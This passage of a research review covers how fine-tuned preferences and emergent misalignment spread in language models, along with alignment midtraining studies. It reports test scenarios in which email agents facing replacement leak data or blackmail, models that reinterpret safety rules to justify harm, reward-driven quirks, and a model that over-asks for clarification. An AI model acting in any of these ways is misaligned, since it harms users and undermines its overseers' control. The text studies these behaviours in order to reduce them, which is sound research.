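The average rank correlation between distance and harm was -0.73, so groups further from the training data usually scored lower on harm. For the original models it was only -0.07. The first three steps don't involve the fine-tuned model, so a developer could make this prediction before training.

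The correlation describes groups of prompts, and averaging over 20 prompts removes most of the noise. If the relationship is linear and the noise is independent, a correlation of about -0.23 across individual prompts would be enough to produce -0.73 across groups of 20. Distance would account for about 5% of the variation between individual prompts. The method may therefore be good at showing which regions a preference reaches but poor at predicting the answer to a particular question. Li and colleagues also reported results for the best layer of each model, although many other layers showed the same trend.

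The scores are only moderately reliable. On 200 answers, the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the researchers' hand ratings, and two other AI judges agreed with the first about as well. Random scoring errors are more likely to hide a trend than to create one. A more worrying possibility is that the trend comes from some other property of the prompts that varies with distance. In the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data, and they also give a model more freedom to say something harmful. The insecure-code data showed no strong link between open-endedness and distance, so open-endedness can't be the whole explanation.

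### The same content as advice and as code

If closeness to the training data matters, a developer should be able to change how far a behaviour spreads by rewriting the data in a different format. Li and colleagues tried this with the medical advice, insecure code, and unpopular tastes that Woodruff had used. In one of the original examples, a user asks what kind of music the model likes, and the model says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. In the rewritten version, the user asks for a function that returns the model's favourite music, and the model writes code that returns the same sentence. They also turned the insecure code into conversations in which a user asks for programming advice.

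The code format produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice format on the eight questions from the original work on emergent misalignment. Those questions are conversational, and so more like advice than code, which fits the similarity view. The result doesn't rule out the speaker view, because a person who expresses a taste in conversation reveals more about themselves than a programmer whose function returns a string.

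Format also affected what the models learned internally. Soligo and colleagues had earlier extracted a direction in each misaligned model's activity that could strengthen or weaken the misalignment. The directions were nearly the same across models trained on different datasets, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, which suggested a single mechanism behind all emergent misalignment. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with data in more varied formats. In the table, 1 means two directions are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

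| Model | Training datasets compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | -0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | -0.12 |

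An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model instead raised it to 15.3%. Removing a direction that helps one narrowly trained model can evidently make another worse.

### Politics, news and cooking

Studies of more ordinary preferences provide less evidence than studies of emergent misalignment, and their results are less consistent. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) reports that models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted less on test questions that were less similar in meaning to the training data. The training still affected results on a separate task that measured gender bias, so the preference weakened with distance but did not disappear.

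The same researchers also trained models on invented documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnosis. This changed the models' attitudes on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or on practical tasks. The form of the training data may therefore affect how far a preference spreads. If so, the plain-text part of the Bioalignment training may have had a narrower effect than the part written as instructions.

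Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied preference training directly in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained models to summarise informal Reddit posts and then tested them on news articles. An AI judge compared each summary with a human-written one, and the win rate is how often the judge preferred the model's summary. The table gives the results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. GRPO and PPO, the last two methods in the table, score summaries that the model writes during training, while DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs.

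| Training on Reddit data | Win rate on Reddit | Win rate on news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| Example summaries | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| Examples, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Examples, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| Examples, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |

The untrained model already did 29 points worse on news than on Reddit, so the DPO model's 32-point gap is weak evidence that the learned preference fades. A better measure is what DPO added to the model trained on examples, which was 30 points on Reddit and 22 on news. Converted to the choice model's scores, the gains were 1.80 on Reddit and 0.90 on news, so about half of the effect carried over.

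The other two methods don't fit this pattern. They added 23 and 24 points on news, about as much as DPO, but on Reddit GRPO added only 3 points and PPO lost 15. If a preference only weakened as text became less like the training posts, it couldn't be stronger on news than on those posts. Win rates probably also reflect general skill at summarising, so they are only a rough measure of a preference's strength. In a second model, OLMo, DPO after the same example training made little difference on either kind of text.

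Karouzos and colleagues also trained models on answers from a forum for engineers and tested them on questions from a forum for cooks. The Llama model trained with DPO won 60.7% of comparisons on engineering and 61.5% on cooking. However, models trained this way often answered cooking questions the way an engineer would. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, one model explained how the vegetables manage fat and prevent smoke and fires. The preference for an engineer's style of explanation had spread to cooking questions, but the win rate didn't reflect this because the judge considered such answers helpful. Both forums are on Reddit and consist of practical questions and answers, which may be why the model treated them alike.

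### How fast a preference fades

If learned preferences weaken as contexts become less similar to those in training, classifying each one as either a conditional rule or an unconditional bias is too coarse. A purely unconditional bias is equally strong in every context, and a strict conditional rule has no effect outside its context. Most learned preferences would lie between these extremes, so researchers would need to ask how quickly each one weakens.

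The two-weight derivation from the simplicity view already implies this kind of fading. It compared prompts that carry the full context signal *s* with prompts that carry none, but a question about farm machinery might carry part of the signal for engineering. Suppose a prompt carries a fraction *f* of it. Since c = s·b, the preference on that prompt is b + c·f·s, or b(1 + f·s²). Substituting b = m / (1 + s²) gives:

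preference = m × (1 + f·s²) / (1 + s²)

Here *m* is the strength of the preference on the training data. The table shows how often a model chooses the favoured option over an equally good one when *m* = 4.

| Share of the context signal present (f) | Moderate signal (s = 1) | Strong signal (s = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 98% | 98% |
| Two-thirds | 97% | 94% |
| One-third | 94% | 83% |
| None | 88% | 60% |

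The formula is a measure of similarity. If a training prompt is the pair of numbers (1, s) and a new prompt is (1, f·s), multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 1 + f·s². Doing the same for the training prompt with itself gives 1 + s². The first result divided by the second is the fraction of the preference that carries over. In this simple case, the simplicity view and the similarity view describe the same process. When the context signal s is weak, all prompts are nearly alike by this measure, so the preference spreads widely.

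If the preference fades, its scope also depends on its strength. With a strong signal (s = 3), the model would still choose a biological solution that is worse by 0.5 more often than not on any prompt with at least 3% of the engineering signal. For a solution that is worse by 2, the prompt would need about 44% of the signal. The preference then has a wider scope when the options are close in quality than when one is clearly better, so someone testing a Bioaligned model would have to vary the subject and the gap in quality together.

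### Which kind of similarity matters

Any two prompts are alike in some respects, so the view makes predictions only once someone chooses a measure of similarity. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues argue in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that the important similarity is between the inputs' gradients. The gradient for an input lists, for each weight, how much the model's output would change if that weight changed slightly. When two inputs have overlapping gradients, training that changes the answer to one tends to change the answer to the other.

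They prove a lower limit on the spread for models trained on a few examples to minimise squared error:

average squared change elsewhere ≥ constant × overlap² × average squared change on the training examples

The overlap measures how strongly the weight changes available to training also affect outputs on other inputs. If it is well above zero, some spread is unavoidable, even when training changes the weights very little. In experiments on linear and simple non-linear models, this overlap predicted the spread, but the distance between inputs did not. The lower limit on spread becomes weaker as the number of training examples grows, and the experiments didn't include large language models, so its relevance to a typical preference dataset is uncertain.

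Li and colleagues used another measure of similarity, based on activations, and it failed in some of their own tests. When they added random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, which barely changed the meaning, the harm scores for a single question varied by 52 to 74 points on average, depending on the model. Distance from the training data predicted almost none of this variation, with correlations of -0.06 to -0.12. It did little better when they paraphrased the questions.

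A direction in the original model's activations, fitted to the fine-tuned model's harm scores, predicted some of the variation, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75. This shows that the effect of the extra tokens isn't random, but the method needs scores from a model that has already been fine-tuned, so it can't predict the effect before training.

Similarity of subject predicts the spread even less reliably. Graham and colleagues wrote food-safety answers in the voice of a wellness magazine. Training on these answers raised a model's credulity by 0.55 on architecture, 0.49 on health and only 0.21 on science. A defender of the similarity view could reply that the architecture questions might be close to the training data in the model's representation. That may be true, but researchers would need to measure that closeness separately, because if they infer it from the spread, no result could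 count against the view.

### Prediction without explanation

Even an accurate distance measure does not explain why the model puts two prompts close together. They might share a format, they might call for the same kind of speaker, or the model might lack a strong signal that separates their contexts, as the simplicity view would suggest. In each case, distance would correctly predict how the preference spreads, but another view would explain why.

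Distance may also partly reflect how easily a prompt's answer changes under any training. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured how strongly the first step of fine-tuning pushed a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards misaligned answers on 75 groups of prompts. These measurements predicted how far the answers would move later in training, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. But across prompts, the push from insecure code had a correlation of 0.99 with the push from identical code presented as teaching material. The measurements were therefore predictive mostly because some prompts' answers are easier to move than others, whatever the training data.

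The original model alone can't determine which questions get harmful answers after training. Zhang and colleagues point out that if it did, every harmful dataset would affect the same questions to the same degree, and they found otherwise. A useful control would check whether distance from the medical data is a better predictor of a medically trained model's behaviour than distance from the financial data.

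Distances measured before training also can't account for choices made during training. Mukherjee and colleagues, for example, changed how far unsafe advice spread just by updating different layers.

Li and colleagues present their results as evidence against the persona account, concluding that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a general evil persona. They compared fine-tuned models with original models that they had either instructed to be evil or shown eight evil answers. The correlation between distance and harm averaged -0.75 for the fine-tuned models, -0.08 for the instructed models and +0.43 for the models shown evil answers.

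The average of -0.08 hides large differences between models. The correlation was -0.66 for the instructed Olmo model, almost the same as for its fine-tuned counterpart, but +0.69 for the instructed Gemma model. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the persona theorists, because an instruction to be evil applies to every prompt, whereas insecure code suggests a more particular character, who might appear mainly in conversations like those in the training data. The persona selection model allows for such context-dependent characters, so fading is evidence against a persona that is equally active everywhere, but not against personas in general. The differing misalignment directions might also belong to different characters, such as a saboteur and a reckless adviser.

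Nadaf provides some support for this reply. He had the original model read identical answers twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a careful one, and recorded the difference in its activity. The differences were similar across four unrelated domains, with an overlap of 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 expected by chance. Removing the directions of these differences from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model's activity made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

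The model therefore represented reckless speakers similarly across subjects before it saw any harmful training data, and even unrelated subjects could be alike in this respect. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't isolate what makes the behaviour spread. The experiment also covered only one model.

Similarity has the most trouble explaining how a model's answers change. Terry's models shifted their political opinions after training on sports teams. A distance score might have predicted which questions would be affected, but not whether support for gun rights would rise or fall. Likewise, similarity might explain why training on old bird names affected a question about the number of American states, but not why the answer became 38.

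## When a broad reading is the correct inference

The four views describe how far a learned preference spreads but leave open how far it should. The models that gave extreme political answers after training on economics clearly applied their preference too broadly. In other cases, the trainers may have wanted the preference to apply broadly, and a model that confined it to the training context would have misunderstood them.

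### Intent, evidence and strength

Suppose a company trains a purchasing assistant on stationery orders, rewarding it for choosing the cheaper of two equally good products. When the assistant later has to buy laptops, it favours cheaper ones too. Whether this is the correct inference from its training depends on three things.

The broad reading is correct only if the company wanted thrift in general. If the company only wanted to cut its stationery budget, the assistant has learned too broad a preference, even if its guess was reasonable.

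The assistant's evidence must also favour thrift over other values that fit the same orders. For example, the cheaper pens might all have come from local suppliers. An assistant that learned to prefer local suppliers would then match every training label and hold a broad value, but not the company's.

The preference must also give way when the cheaper product is much worse. The choice model from earlier shows that a preference with a wide scope can still do this. The table gives the chance that the assistant buys the cheaper product under three preferences it might have learned.

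| Learned preference | Equally good pens | Pens worse by 3 | Equally good laptops | Laptops worse by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide and weak (b = 1, c = 0) | 73% | 12% | 73% | 12% |
| Wide and strong (b = 4, c = 0) | 98% | 73% | 98% | 73% |
| Narrow and strong (b = 0, c = 4) | 98% | 73% | 50% | 5% |

The wide, weak preference affects every purchase but rarely leads to a bad one. An assistant with no preference would still buy the much worse laptop 5% of the time, because the choice model includes some randomness. If the assistant keeps buying unusable laptops, its preference is too strong. Narrowing the scope of that preference would stop the assistant from buying bad laptops, but it would still buy the company pens that don't write.

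The intended value includes how much the preference should yield to other considerations. A company might accept slightly worse laptops to save money, but not a fire alarm that fails. Some values, such as a rule against helping a poisoner, should outweigh almost anything, and a model that set them aside to give a more useful answer would have learned them too weakly.

One small experiment comes close to showing a correct broad reading. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to give weight to animal suffering. The training examples were ordinary requests for advice on subjects that affect animals, such as food, clothing and pest control. On 200 new prompts, which included roleplay and creative writing, the model showed more concern for animals than the original did, so the value extended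 beyond advice. When someone asked it to set up automatic testing for a software project, where the value was irrelevant, it gave a normal technical answer and didn't mention animals. The 200 prompts measured only expressed concern, so they don't show whether the model would recommend a much worse product to spare an animal.

### Whether narrow examples point to a narrow rule

Someone who looked through a thousand stationery orders might wonder why the company never included a laptop. If the company wanted thrift everywhere, it would be an odd coincidence for every order to be for stationery.

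The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum made this idea precise as the *size principle*. If examples come at random from the situations a rule covers, a rule that covers fewer situations gives each example a higher probability. Fei Xu and Tenenbaum used the principle to explain how people learn words. A learner who hears a new word applied to one Dalmatian might think it means "dog". After hearing it applied to three Dalmatians and no other dog, the learner should suspect it means "Dalmatian".

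Suppose general thrift covers ten equally common kinds of purchase, including stationery. An example drawn at random from all ten has a 1 in 10 chance of being about stationery. If the rule covers only stationery, the chance is 1. Each stationery example therefore favours the narrow rule by 10 to 1. The table begins with odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the broad rule, as in the earlier calculation.

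| Stationery examples seen | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 to 1 for the broad rule |
| 1 | 2 to 1 for the broad rule |
| 2 | 5 to 1 for the narrow rule |
| 3 | 50 to 1 for the narrow rule |
| 10 | 500 million to 1 for the narrow rule |

The earlier calculation left the odds unchanged because it considered only the labels. The size principle gets its evidence from the prompts.

This evidence depends on the assumption about sampling. The company may have used stationery orders because it had no other records, in which case their narrowness isn't evidence of what it wanted. Suppose the learner gives this a 20% probability. An all-stationery dataset then has a probability of at least 20% even if the broad rule is correct, so the data can favor the narrow rule by at most a factor of 5. Even after a million examples, the odds would still be about 4 to 1 for the broad rule. Developers often use whatever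 data are easiest to get, so a learner shouldn't give much weight to a dataset's narrowness.

### What the training loss leaves out

To use the size principle at all, a learner has to consider how probable the prompts were. The probability of a training example has two parts:

log P(prompt and answer) = log P(prompt) + log P(answer given prompt)

The size principle depends on how likely each prompt was to be chosen. Fine-tuning on conversations usually trains the model only to predict the response given the prompt, and the standard methods for preference pairs likewise compare two answers to a given prompt. The stationery examples therefore produce the same loss whether the company picked them at random from all its purchases or had nothing else to use.

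Hsu and Griffiths (2009), in *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning*, showed how much the difference between generative and discriminative learners can matter. A *generative* learner models where its examples come from, so it can treat the absence of an example as evidence, while a *discriminative* learner models only the labels. Hsu and Griffiths gave both kinds of learner an artificial language with four verbs and three word orders, and labelled each sentence as grammatical or ungrammatical. One verb appeared 18 times in the first word order, always labelled grammatical, 6 times in the third, always labelled ungrammatical, and never in the second.

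The generative learner, a hierarchical Bayesian model, inferred that the missing combination was ungrammatical. The discriminative learner was a logistic regression, which has the same form as the choice model, with separate weights for each verb, each word order and each combination of the two. It had no data on the missing combination, so that weight stayed at zero. The verb and the word order had both mostly appeared in correct sentences, so their weights were positive, and the model classified the combination as grammatical. A preference model trained only on stationery similarly has no data that could produce a separate weight for laptops.

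The researchers then taught the language to 22 people. In one condition, the sentences were presented as the speech of an adult who was always correct and a child who was always wrong. In the other, people guessed whether each sentence was correct and received feedback. Everyone saw the same sentences with the same labels, but those who had listened to the adult and child overwhelmingly rejected the missing combination, while most of those who had guessed accepted it (p = 0.007). *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, a later paper by Hsu and Griffiths, presents this sensitivity to sampling as a general prediction of probabilistic models of language learning.

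But people in the guessing condition used the combination in only 20% of the sentences they produced with that verb. A test of which answers a learner accepts can therefore suggest a wider scope than a test of what the learner produces.

Pretraining covers whole documents, as did the plain-text part of the Bioalignment training, so language models are not purely discriminative. A model may have learned from this text that teachers choose examples to show the range of a rule. It could apply that knowledge to a list of examples in a prompt, where it can see that they all concern stationery. Fine-tuning processes the examples in small batches, so the model has little chance to notice what is missing from the whole set. Fine-tuning could therefore give the preference a wider scope than prompting with the same examples would, but this is a conjecture.

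### Rewards written for one setting

A more cautious way to treat a narrow training context comes from robotics. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats the reward a designer writes down as a proxy for the true reward the designer has in mind. The learner receives the proxy, a description of the setting the designer wrote it for, and a set of candidate true rewards, then estimates how probable each candidate is.

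To do this, it needs an assumption about how designers choose. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains it, a designer is likely to choose a proxy that produces truly good behaviour in the training environment. A simple way to write this is:

P(proxy given true reward) ∝ e^(a × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

A larger *a* means a more careful designer. The formula has no term for other environments, so if two possible true rewards rate the behaviour equally in training, the proxy is no evidence for either over the other.

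Suppose the purchasing assistant has to choose a fire alarm, and it considers two possible true rewards. The cheap alarm is better by 1 point if the company wants thrift everywhere, and worse by 10 if the company wants thrift only where failure is harmless. Both rewards rank stationery the same way, so the training leaves the prior odds unchanged. If those odds are 20 to 1 in favour of thrift everywhere, the cheap alarm is better by about 0.5 points on average, and an assistant that maximised the average would buy it.

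A learner using inverse reward design can find the situations in which its estimates of the reward vary widely and choose plans that avoid them. Here it would buy the reliable alarm or ask someone at the company. Such an assistant could extend thrift to laptops, where a mistake would do little harm, but refuse to extend it to safety equipment without more evidence.

Under the size principle, a narrow range of training data is evidence for a narrow rule, but under inverse reward design it isn't evidence about settings the designer didn't consider. Inverse reward design seems closer to how developers work, because a developer who writes a reward for stationery usually hasn't decided what should happen with fire alarms.

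*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to several environments. The designer writes a separate reward for each one, and the learner treats them as independent evidence about a single true reward. If the company's reward for safety equipment ignored price, the learner could rule out the possibility that the company wants thrift everywhere.

Ordinary fine-tuning has no step like this. It makes rewarded answers more probable without listing the different intentions that could explain the rewards. A developer can still convey intent in another form, such as text that explains why the company prefers cheaper products.

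### Two explanations for the same taste in cheese

The best-known test of this idea is in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, May 2026), which added a stage called *midtraining* between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, a model was trained on invented documents that discuss its Model Spec, a written account of how the model should behave and why. Fine-tuning then gave the model examples of that behaviour.

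Researchers wrote two specs that recommended the same cheeses for different reasons. One explained the preferences by affordability, and the other by a liking for American culture. They trained one Llama 3.1-8B base model on documents about the first spec and another on documents about the second. They then gave both models identical fine-tuning on conversations that expressed the cheese preferences, with statements such as "I prefer cream cheese over Brie". These conversations were consistent with both values, and also with a taste in cheese that reflected no wider value.

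The models generalised differently. The model given the affordability documents consistently preferred affordable items in areas the cheese conversations didn't cover, such as art, transport and fashion. The model given the pro-America documents agreed more often with pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. The researchers repeated the training with four random seeds.

The cheese conversations can't have caused this difference, because they were identical. The researchers also trained models on the documents followed by general instruction data, with no cheese conversations. These models also moved towards the values in their documents, but less than the models trained on both the documents and the cheese conversations.

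Bayesian inference can account for both parts of this result. In the invented figures below, the documents have made affordability much more likely than pro-America values, but the learner still assigns a 50% probability to having no such preferences. A cheese answer has a 90% probability under each of the first three hypotheses and 50% under the last.

| Hypothesis about the model's preferences | After the documents | After ten cheese answers |
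|---|---|---|
| It values affordability | 40% | 80% |
| It values American culture | 2% | 4% |
| It likes certain cheeses and nothing more | 8% | 16% |
| It has no such preferences | 50% | 0.3% |

The cheese answers don't change the odds of affordability to American culture, which stay at 20 to 1, as the posterior-odds argument requires. But they double the probability of affordability because they almost rule out the last hypothesis.

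Alternatively, the cheese conversations may have taught the models to state preferences of any kind, making values from the documents easier to observe. Terry suspected something similar in the models trained on sports teams. A control could combine the documents with conversations about preferences unrelated to either value, such as favourite colours. If these had the same effect as the cheese conversations, the models would not have treated the taste in cheese as evidence of a value.

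The experiment meets two of the conditions for a correct broad reading, since the researchers had a wider value in mind and the documents gave the model evidence for it. The researchers measured how often each model preferred items that matched its value. This shows the value's scope but not its strength, so the affordability model might still choose an affordable item that hardly works.

### From conversations to an email agent

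Li and colleagues next tried the method on a more serious problem, *agentic misalignment*. In these tests, a model works as a company's email agent and encounters evidence that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking private data or endangering an employee.

The spec for this experiment explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model should distrust arguments that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were all single exchanges in ordinary conversation. The table shows how often the models misbehaved as email agents. The middle row gives the results for a comparison method that used demonstrations with written reasoning but no documents.

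| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents and demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The intended value spread from short conversations to long tasks with tools, where acting on it meant accepting replacement. Neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone came close to this result. Adding 41 million tokens of documents reduced the number of demonstrations needed for the same performance by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and whether the demonstrations included reasoning.

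The documents helped less when demonstrations were plentiful. Given enough demonstrations with reasoning, up to 80,000 in all, Qwen3 came close to zero misbehaviour with or without the documents. The test could no longer distinguish the methods at that point, and the scaling experiment used only one seed. Documents may matter most when a developer can demonstrate only a little of what they want.

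A low rate of harm might also mean that training had damaged the model, since a confused agent is less able to carry out blackmail. De la Fuente and Conmy found that the released Qwen3 models had become worse at GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. When they repeated the fine-tuning stage with some of Qwen3's own answers to ordinary questions mixed in, most of the lost accuracy returned and the rate of harm stayed low. Damage is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement.

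They also tested how long the behaviour lasted by training the released models further on harmless, unrelated examples. At the worst point, the model trained on demonstrations alone had lost 88% of its improvement, and the model also trained on the documents had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) responds to a similar worry about whether concern for animals would last by arguing that underlying values, unlike trained refusals, are consistent with a model's existing fine-tuning. But the unrelated examples used on the released models didn't oppose the trained value either, and they still weakened it.

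### Rules and reasons

If a model extends a preference based on its purpose, a spec that explains the purpose should work better than a bare list of rules. Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. One gave only the rules, one added explanations of the values behind them, and one added detailed subrules of about the same total length as the explanations.

Both additions reduced misbehaviour in the email tests, so the study doesn't show that explanations can replace detail. Their effects differed more on what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets one of its safety rules to justify a harmful action.

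| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and explained values | 2% | 0% |

Policy misuse is an error about scope: the model applies a rule to a case that the rule's purpose doesn't cover. Explanations reduced this error the most, at least in Qwen2.5. Qwen3's rates were so low that the gap between the two longer specs means little.

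De la Fuente and Conmy tested the effect of a stated reason on a much simpler behaviour. They trained a small Qwen model to put its final answers to maths questions in a box, and wanted it to box its answers to every other kind of question too. When trained on examples alone, the model boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other questions. When each training answer began with "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", the rate rose to 94.5%. The rate was 97.4% when the researchers also excluded the boxed answers from the loss, so the model didn't need direct training on them.

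One of their controls makes this result hard to interpret. They replaced the reason with the sentence "This is one question from a larger set of problems", which has nothing to do with boxes, and the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers. The replacement produced about 60% of the gain that the real reason did. Other neutral sentences gave rates of 21.5% or more. The researchers have no explanation for this. Perhaps the model learned to begin every answer with the sentence, which then acted as a cue for the box. Whatever the cause, a sentence can widen the scope of a behaviour without containing any information about the trainer's purpose.

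### Gemini and the habit of asking questions

In June 2026, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind described trying the same approach on Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model. The team wrote a list of good traits, trained the model on documents about a Gemini that had them, and then fine-tuned it on conversations that displayed them. They tested the model in situations far from the training data, such as an email agent facing replacement and a therapist whose client has delusions.

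Fine-tuning on conversations improved the results on every alignment test. Midtraining helped on most of them and often added to the effect of fine-tuning. It was also hard to get right, and the team spent many weeks without a positive result. Early versions could list the intended traits when asked about important values but didn't reliably show them in conversation, so a model can apparently have evidence about what its trainers want without acting on it.

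The team's training also produced a broad reading that was clearly wrong. The team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous, and wrote sensible examples of the model doing so. But the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?". According to the team, a dataset full of examples of the form "if X then Y" teaches a model to "always do Y", because X is true in every example. This is the context-blind reading, and it occurred in a model close to those that people use.

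The trait document that worked best also explained how to balance the traits against each other and when not to follow them. This fits the idea that evidence about intent can limit a preference as well as extend it. The team didn't test this part separately, though, so the improvement may have had another cause.

### Inference and luck

A model can also learn the right scope by luck. Suppose the purchasing assistant learned general thrift only because "choose the cheaper product" was the easiest rule to learn. It would have learned the same rule even if the company had included a note saying that the policy applied only to stationery. An assistant that had inferred the company's purpose would have used the note to learn a narrower preference.

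To test whether a model got a broad value right by luck, a developer can keep the demonstrations fixed and change the evidence about intent. If the scope of the learned value stays the same, the model didn't infer it from that evidence. This matters because a model that was right by luck will probably also be too broad when the developer wants a narrow value.

The cheese experiment passes one version of this test, since different documents led to different values. But both sets of documents described a broad value, so the comparison shows that the documents influenced which broad value the model learned, but it doesn't show that they affected whether the learned value was broad. Using documents that said the preferences applied only to cheese would test this directly.

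Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, ran a larger version of the experiment in an invented world, so that the models would have fewer existing associations with it. The model assigns crews to trading voyages under one of two motives. The "Charter" motive requires it to choose among qualified crews by rules of fairness, such as giving priority to those with the least work that year, while the "Coin" motive has it choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained models with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about one motive or the other, and then on 8,192 demonstrations in which both motives led to the same choice. In a second version, they replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with cases in which the motives led to different choices and the demonstrated choice went against the documents.

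| Documents | Follows the documents' motive, ambiguous demonstrations only | Follows it with 2% contrary demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Coin | 92% | 46% |

The first column repeats the cheese result with a larger model. Baines and colleagues regard the collapse in the second column as a sign that midtraining is fragile, and for a developer whose data contain a few mistakes, it is. But the collapse is also roughly what sound inference from the demonstrations would produce. The 8,028 ambiguous examples don't distinguish between the motives, and the other 164 all favour the same one. If each of those 164 favoured it by even 2 to 1, the combined evidence would be overwhelming. If a model ignored them, the scope of its preference would no longer depend on the evidence.

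The models' statements didn't change along with their choices. After the contrary demonstrations, the Charter model still endorsed the Charter in conversation about as often as before, so someone who only talked to it would not have noticed the change.

The same study offers some evidence about the strength of the learned preference. When the researchers raised the price of the crew that the Charter favoured, the model trained on ambiguous demonstrations kept choosing it at about the same rate. This is right for the Charter, which doesn't mention cost, but would be a fault if the value were one that large disadvantages should outweigh. After the 2% of contrary demonstrations, the Charter model became much more sensitive to price.

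The documents were less effective at extending behaviour to rules the demonstrations left out. In one experiment, the demonstrations covered only five of the Charter's seven clauses. Midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gains were smaller when the documents described these two clauses without showing anyone applying them.

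In a separate experiment with an invented version of Python, fine-tuning on some of the language's rules made the models less likely to follow the others, which surprised the researchers. The size principle may explain this, because the other rules were absent from the answers as well as the prompts, and the training loss does cover the answers.

The documents also had less influence under reinforcement learning. With ordinary fine-tuning on ambiguous demonstrations, the Charter documents raised a Gemma model's rate of Charter choices by 34 points compared with unrelated documents. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew. When the models did reason in writing, the Charter model sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and still chose the cheapest crew. If the company in this invented world had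 wanted the cheapest crew, the models trained by reinforcement learning would have been right mostly by luck.

An earlier OpenAI experiment changed the evidence even more drastically. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes three versions of a model similar in size to o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose well in difficult situations, another on the same number about systems that chose badly, and the third on neither set. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training.

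The documents had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions about similar situations. In most tests of realistic conversation, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. In tests with tools and longer tasks, the three models did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped in conversation by drawing the model's attention to alignment as a subject. The documents were stories about other AI systems and didn't explain any later demonstrations, so the result doesn't contradict the cheese experiment. But it means the improvement in conversation can't have come from a lesson that only the good examples taught.

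## Preferences that spread in released models

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the training data and then measured how far the preference spread. With released models, someone usually notices odd behaviour first, and the developer then searches a long, complicated training process for its cause. The evidence about causes is weaker, but it comes from the ordinary training of models that millions of people use.

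### Goblins in ChatGPT

Until March 2026, ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) asked the model for playful language and enthusiasm for science. OpenAI also rewarded this style during reinforcement learning, but only when the Nerdy prompt was present.

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), this reward unintentionally favoured metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. The company compared answers to the same problem with and without the words "goblin" and "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward tended to score the answers with those words higher.

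The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses produced the remaining 33.3%, so the ratio between the two rates was:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78

Goblins were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. The habit was largely conditional, but a third of the mentions came from responses where the reward had never applied. Some of those mentions must have been legitimate, since people ask ChatGPT about fantasy games. The reward probably doesn't explain the whole 78-fold gap either, because the Nerdy prompt calls for playful language.

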